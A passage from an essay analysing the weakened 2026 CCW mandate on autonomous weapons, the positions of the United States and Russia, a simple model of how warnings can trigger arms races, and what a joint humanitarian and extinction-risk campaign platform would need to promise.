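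The final mandate gives the CCW's expert group the two years that Schialer wanted, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but it drops the commitment to a treaty. According to Jurist, member states will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Løvold edits a newsletter from Lex International, a group that advocates stronger international law, and he blames both powers in his headline. Reuters, which has no such stake, also attributes the weakened outcome to Russia's opposition and names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Belarus and North Korea had joined those three in voting against the October resolution. Stop Killer Robots thinks about a dozen states oppose a treaty altogether.

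The importance of the lost words is debatable. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament, and a diplomat who wanted new law told Reuters that it "could have been much worse". Russia could have blocked a protocol in 2028 even under the stronger wording, because the CCW would still have needed consensus to adopt it. But a promise to negotiate prohibitions would have made it harder to spend those two years discussing whether prohibitions are needed.

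António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted an agreement in 2026, and ABC News notes that he leaves office at the end of that year. The Red Lines campaign also set itself a 2026 deadline. Governments have now given themselves until 2028 just to draft a text on autonomous weapons.

### The states that would pay

None of the seven governments behind the original proposal is among the leading builders of autonomous weapons, and one of them, Panama, has no army. Such states can still shape the law, as Norway and Austria did with cluster munitions. But the humanitarian coalition is weakest among governments that expect to rely on the weapons, whose behavior a treaty would change most.

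Pakistan is a partial exception. It is funding military AI with India's in mind, but it also told the Review Conference that the decision on a mandate "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Its reason to accept limits seems to be India's weapons, rather than distant victims or the end of humanity.

The United States now answers the humanitarian argument in humanitarian terms. Edwards describes a working paper of 4 November in which it proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument. It argued that governments could adopt and update voluntary rules faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the states that ratified it. It also said that autonomy, properly used, can "reduce the risks to civilians", so hampering "responsible innovation" would go against the CCW's humanitarian purpose.

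This suggests that campaigners can stigmatise "killer robots" only so far. Shame worked against landmines because few governments wanted to defend a weapon that blew the legs off children. A government accused of wanting killer robots can reply that it wants more careful weapons, and nobody has a photograph that proves it wrong. It can also join in the condemnation without giving up much. If the stigma attaches only to machines that fire by themselves, an army whose officers spend twenty seconds approving each target on a computer's list can truthfully say it has no such machines.

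Warnings about all humanity have not moved Washington or Moscow on weapons either. Both governments have heard the two appeals for years, and in November 2026 they resisted binding rules. The extinction framing could still work on them for superintelligence, where the dangers are different. On autonomous weapons, the record so far gives no reason to expect it to succeed where the victims' case has failed.

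### When a warning starts a race

Fear can also push a government to build a weapon. In August 1939 Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. Roosevelt set up a committee, and six years later the United States had an atomic bomb. The letter helped start a nuclear arms race, and Einstein's 1955 warning that such weapons endangered the human species came too late to prevent it.

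A simple model shows when a warning is likely to have this effect. Let *q* be the probability that a rival will secretly build the weapon despite a treaty, *L* the loss to a state that then has to face it unarmed, and *R* the loss it expects from a race in which both sides build. If the state keeps to the treaty, its expected loss is *qL*. If it builds the weapon and the rival follows, it loses *R*. It does better under the treaty when

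*qL* < *R*.

If *q* is 10 per cent, *L* is 100 and *R* is 20, the state's expected loss under the treaty is 10, which is less than *R*, so it should comply. If a report convinces its generals that drone swarms will decide the next war, *L* might rise to 500. The expected loss under the treaty is then 50, which is more than *R*, so the state should build. But if the generals also come to believe that the race itself could end in nuclear war, *R* might rise to 100, and the state should comply again.

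So the effect of a warning depends largely on the kind of danger it describes. Most warnings about drone swarms, including Dario Amodei's, describe what an enemy could do with the weapon, and such warnings raise *L*. A warning raises *R* when it describes something that would harm its own builder, as most extinction warnings about superintelligence do, because they concern a system that nobody can control. For autonomous weapons, the closest equivalent is Anthony Aguirre's argument that fast, unpredictable machines could drag both sides into a nuclear war.

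The model leaves out much, including the people either side kills. It also treats *q* as fixed, although inspections could lower it for weapons easier to recognise than autonomous ones. A government that doubts its rivals will comply has less reason to listen to any warning, however frightening.

### Allies in Geneva

Campaigners have pursued shared goals even though theorists have not settled whether their arguments are compatible. The Future of Life Institute paid for *Slaughterbots* and has worked towards the same treaty as Stop Killer Robots for years. Both groups called for binding rules before the Review Conference. Anna Hehir, the institute's head of military AI governance, told Edwards that "machines should never be able to decide to kill". This is the dignity argument, and a humanitarian campaigner could have made it in the same words.

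The borrowing went in both directions. After the conference, Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, said that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Much like the preamble to the nuclear ban, her phrase refers to both people in a war zone and everyone else.

The institute also contributes money and publicity. In October 2026 it published a survey in which 94 per cent of British respondents wanted a treaty to control how armies use AI weapons, and results were similar in France and Germany. These results should be read with caution, because a treaty to "control" AI weapons could mean almost anything and the institute itself wants one. An earlier Ipsos survey, which Løvold also cites, found broad opposition to fully autonomous weapons across 28 countries. The public therefore already sympathised with the campaign, and it is difficult to know how much of that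 sympathy came from either appeal.

Both groups are also looking beyond the CCW. Hehir wanted states to use every means "both within and beyond" it, and Løvold concludes that governments serious about protecting people will have to go elsewhere. A separate process, like the ones that banned landmines and cluster munitions, would remove the Russian and American vetoes but would probably produce a treaty that neither country signs. A humanitarian campaigner may still want that treaty, since it could help survivors in the states that join and put pressure on the rest. It would offer less to someone whose main fear is a nuclear war between great powers, because those powers would not be in it.

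That could strain the alliance. If governments adopted the compromise that Max Tegmark's guests discussed in 2019, a ban on small weapons only, people who mainly fear swarms might consider the problem solved. A farmer living under larger autonomous drones would then lose those allies.

### What a joint platform would have to promise

A shared platform would need terms that protect the farmer even after the wider danger has receded. The first is a promise not to settle separately. If the major powers offered to outlaw swarms but keep every other autonomous weapon, both movements would have to treat the offer as a partial step and keep pressing for rules on weapons that target people. Without that promise, affected communities would be giving their stories to a campaign that could stop as soon as richer countries felt safe.

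The platform would also have to cover the software that people have encountered. Van Rooijen's statement refers to "AI in the targeting cycle", which is broad enough to include Lavender. At a minimum, both movements would have to demand that armies tell bereaved families what the software proposed, and that care for the injured not depend on what it proposed.

Some rules would serve both groups with little compromise. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The first ban would protect people where armies already use such weapons. The second would address the fear of machines escalating a war on their own and also help civilians near an unpredictable weapon.

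Organisations concerned with extinction could show good faith by paying for survivors' travel, interpreters and legal help. They have had access to very large donations, while humanitarian groups can no longer afford to bring many survivors to conferences. They would have to let survivors' own organisations choose who goes and what they ask for, because otherwise they would be paying survivors to make somebody else's argument.

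Survivors would also need a say in which demands the campaign may trade away. The decisive bargaining in Geneva happened in a closed meeting of diplomats early on a Saturday, when a tired majority gave up one word after another to keep two governments in the talks. Campaigners cannot consult a village in Iraq at half past two in the morning, so they would have to ask its people beforehand which words they were willing to give up.
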